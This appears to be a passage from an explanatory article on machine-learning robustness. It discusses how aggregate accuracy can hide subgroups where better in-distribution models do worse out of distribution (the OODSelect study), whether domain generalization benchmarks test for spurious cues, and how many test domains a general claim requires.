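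HARMONY is also a poor measure of how large a gap is. Suppose 80% of the questions form one cluster and 20% another. A model with accuracies of 84% and 30% on these clusters has a HARMONY of 0.39, and so does a model with accuracies of 60% and 50%, because b shrinks along with the gap. A model that is equally accurate on both has a HARMONY of 0.72, since the clusters still differ in size. A model's accuracy on each cluster is more useful to a reader.

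Inferring groups from the data requires an assumption that the data can't supply. One method assumes that questions belong together if the model treats them alike. The problem is more serious when training a robust model. If an object's shape and colour each match its label in 80% of the images, swapping the roles of shape and colour would leave the dataset's statistics unchanged. No algorithm that sees only these statistics can tell which cue is misleading.

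A common shortcut is to treat the training examples an ordinary model gets wrong as the neglected group and give them more weight. This works if the ordinary model relies on colour when it should rely on shape. If it already relies on shape, it mostly misclassifies images with unusual shapes, and giving those more weight pushes the new model towards colour. Information about which cue to use has to come from elsewhere, for example from a few group labels or from domains that differ in how reliable one cue is. Domain labels don't help if the reliability of each cue is the same in every domain.

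### Images on which better models do worse

Hidden groups can also reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Take three models, listed in order of rising ID accuracy, and a test domain in which 80% of the images are of one kind and 20% of another:

| Test images | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind (80%) | 60 | 72 | 84 |
| Second kind (20%) | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| All | 58 | 65.6 | 73.2 |

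Models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the whole test set, but they have lower OOD accuracy on a fifth of the images. The pooled score does not show this reversal.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such images with a method called OODSelect, which needs no group labels:

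1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the training domains, with different architectures, settings and initial weights.
2. Measure the ID accuracy of each model, and record which OOD examples it gets right.
3. Fix a size S, and look for the S examples on which OOD accuracy falls most consistently as ID accuracy rises.
4. Repeat this for other sizes.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues instead give every example a weight between 0 and 1, collect the weights in a list s, and adjust them by gradient descent to minimize

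$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \lVert s \rVert_1\big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples. The second keeps the sum of the weights near S. The method uses 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search and 20% to report the result, so a subset counts only if the same reversal appears in models not used to choose or tune it.

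The table gives the largest subset they list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Test domain | Examples | Correlation, all | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | One hospital's collection | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| CivilComments | One group of comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
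| VLCS | LabelMe | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | One camera location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 |
| PACS | Sketch | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 |

The next size tested on CivilComments was 50,000, where the correlation was 0.98, so the true limit lies between that size and the previous one. The Camelyon17 rows do not use the official WILDS test set, which has 85,054 image patches.

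Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set. Small subsets of the most misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, because nearly every model fails on them. Choosing the images that look least like the training data didn't find the reversals either. At the Terra Incognita location, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out, such as centred bobcats in daylight, resemble the training data. In the X-rays, a label for certain conditions of the lung's lining was more common in the selected subset (68%) than overall (61%), but this small difference leaves most of the reversal unexplained.

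The size of a subset overstates how many images are reversed. In the three-model example, images of the second kind make up 20% of the test set. Adding enough images of the first kind to make up another 15% gives a mixture on which the models' accuracies are 54.3%, 53.7% and 53.1%. Accuracy still falls, so OODSelect could report a subset of 35%, although only 20% of the test set shows the reversal. The correlation is close to −1 even though the drops are tiny, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the slope. The 77% for X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse on three quarters of the patients.

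Wrong labels are another possible cause. In a two-class task, a model that correctly classifies a mislabelled image is scored as wrong, so better models do worse on such images without relying on any misleading cue. The three largest subsets in the table all come from two-class tasks, and the X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines. The comparison with the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, since weak models often match a wrong label by chance.

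One result from vision-language models with no training on these tasks counts against this explanation. Models with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00 on five of the datasets. Wrong labels should lower the scores of accurate vision-language models too, unless these models were close to guessing. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take the result as a sign of robustness, because the ID and OOD images may both be new to these models or may both have been in their training data.

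The study shows that accuracy on the line can hold overall but fail on large groups of examples. It gives weaker evidence that misleading cues are the reason. Salaudeen and colleagues also made their main claim more cautious. In the preprint they call the line "often an artifact" of pooling, and in the published version they write that it "can be" one.

### Can these benchmarks test for misleading cues?

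Researchers use domain generalization benchmarks to compare methods that should stop a model from relying on misleading cues. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most of these benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that their shifts don't penalize this reliance. If they did, the models that exploit the cues best would gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy. On most benchmarks, OOD accuracy instead rises with ID accuracy, and ERM is often the best method.

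For the shift to penalize it, the cue has to change enough. According to Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, its correlation with the label must reverse out of distribution or become sufficiently weak. A simple case shows how weak is enough. One model follows an object's shape, which gives the right label 75% of the time everywhere. Another follows its colour, which gives the right label 85% of the time in training:

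| How often colour is right in the test domain | Shape model, OOD | Colour model, OOD | Better model, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | Colour |
| 70% | 75% | 70% | Shape |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | Shape |

The colour model always has the higher ID accuracy. In the first row, colour has become less reliable, but the colour model still scores higher on the test. The shape model scores higher only once colour becomes a worse guide than shape, which can happen without the colour cue reversing.

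Most benchmarks fail by this standard. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that many of the image datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined in DomainBed and WILDS lie on the line. So do all seven test sets in the OODSelect table, and iWildCam and FMoW in the experiments of Miller and colleagues. Colored MNIST passes because its third domain reverses the relation between colour and label. The result for Camelyon17 depends on the split. Miller and colleagues found only a weak correlation, whereas the two hospitals in the OODSelect study have correlations of 0.80 and 0.99.

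Passing is also weaker evidence than failing. The theory implies that a benchmark which meets the condition has no strong line, but a benchmark can lack one for other reasons. Liu and colleagues found almost no line between California and Puerto Rico, but a missing column for English proficiency caused most of the drop in accuracy. Noisy accuracies can also blur a line.

A more basic objection is that real shifts may rarely reverse a cue. If so, the benchmarks on the line are the realistic ones, and a rule that admits only benchmarks without a line would select unusual shifts, much as the WILDS rule selects shifts that cause a drop in performance. Some researchers also hold that a correlation that survives in the aggregate isn't spurious. A developer has no reason to remove a cue that stays reliable wherever people use the model.

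Salaudeen and colleagues argue in the OODSelect paper that relying on a cue that holds on average can still harm some people. For example, the link between occupation and gender may exist in both the training and the test data, so a recommendation system that uses it appears to work. Stanford HAI describes a medical case in which some X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well on average but miss untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

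The chest tube example is a good answer to the objection, but the remedy it suggests is to test patients with and without a tube separately, rather than to test at a new hospital. Doctors at other hospitals insert tubes for the same reason, so a model that detects them would probably score well there too. Separating the two groups would expose the problem even with data from a single hospital. The objection therefore holds for average accuracy on new domains, but not for accuracy on groups within them.

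Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest finding better tests by looking for natural interventions, events such as a pandemic that change the usual correlations. They also advise against averaging scores over datasets, because the average can hide a method's gains on the few datasets with a harmful cue.

### How many test domains a claim needs

A claim about how a model performs at new hospitals in general treats the tested hospitals as a sample of all hospitals, and in most collections this sample is tiny. Yu and colleagues point out that the usual definition of domain generalization sets the goal for a single test domain. Meeting that goal doesn't show how the model will perform on another domain.

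ERM's accuracies on the four PACS styles average 85.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. If the four were a random sample of styles, the standard error of the average would be 4.6 points, and a 95% interval would run from about 71% to 100%. Retraining with new random seeds can't narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only four styles. Comparing two methods on the same four styles is more precise, but the result holds only for those styles.

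Tsibulsky and colleagues ask how many training domains would guarantee good results on most new ones. Without any restriction on how domains may differ, no number is enough, even for a linear classifier with two input features. They do obtain a guarantee if the features of each class follow a normal distribution whose shape is the same in every domain, up to its scale. The number of domains then grows in proportion to

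$$\frac{|\mathcal{Y}|^2\,\big(d + \log(|\mathcal{Y}|/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels, d the number of features, ε the share of new domains on which the model may fail, and δ the chance that the guarantee itself is wrong. For two labels, ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 5,500. The constant in front of it is unknown and such bounds are usually pessimistic, but Camelyon17 has five hospitals.

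More domains also help only if they differ in the right way. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, a 2022 paper on learning features that hold across domains, reports experiments that add domains to Colored MNIST. In the domain with the lowest accuracy, the usual link between colour and label is reversed. Adding a domain with the usual link left accuracy there far below typical accuracy, while adding one with the reversed link brought the two much closer. A developer who collects data from ten more hospitals with the same habits may therefore gain less than one who adds a single hospital with different habits.
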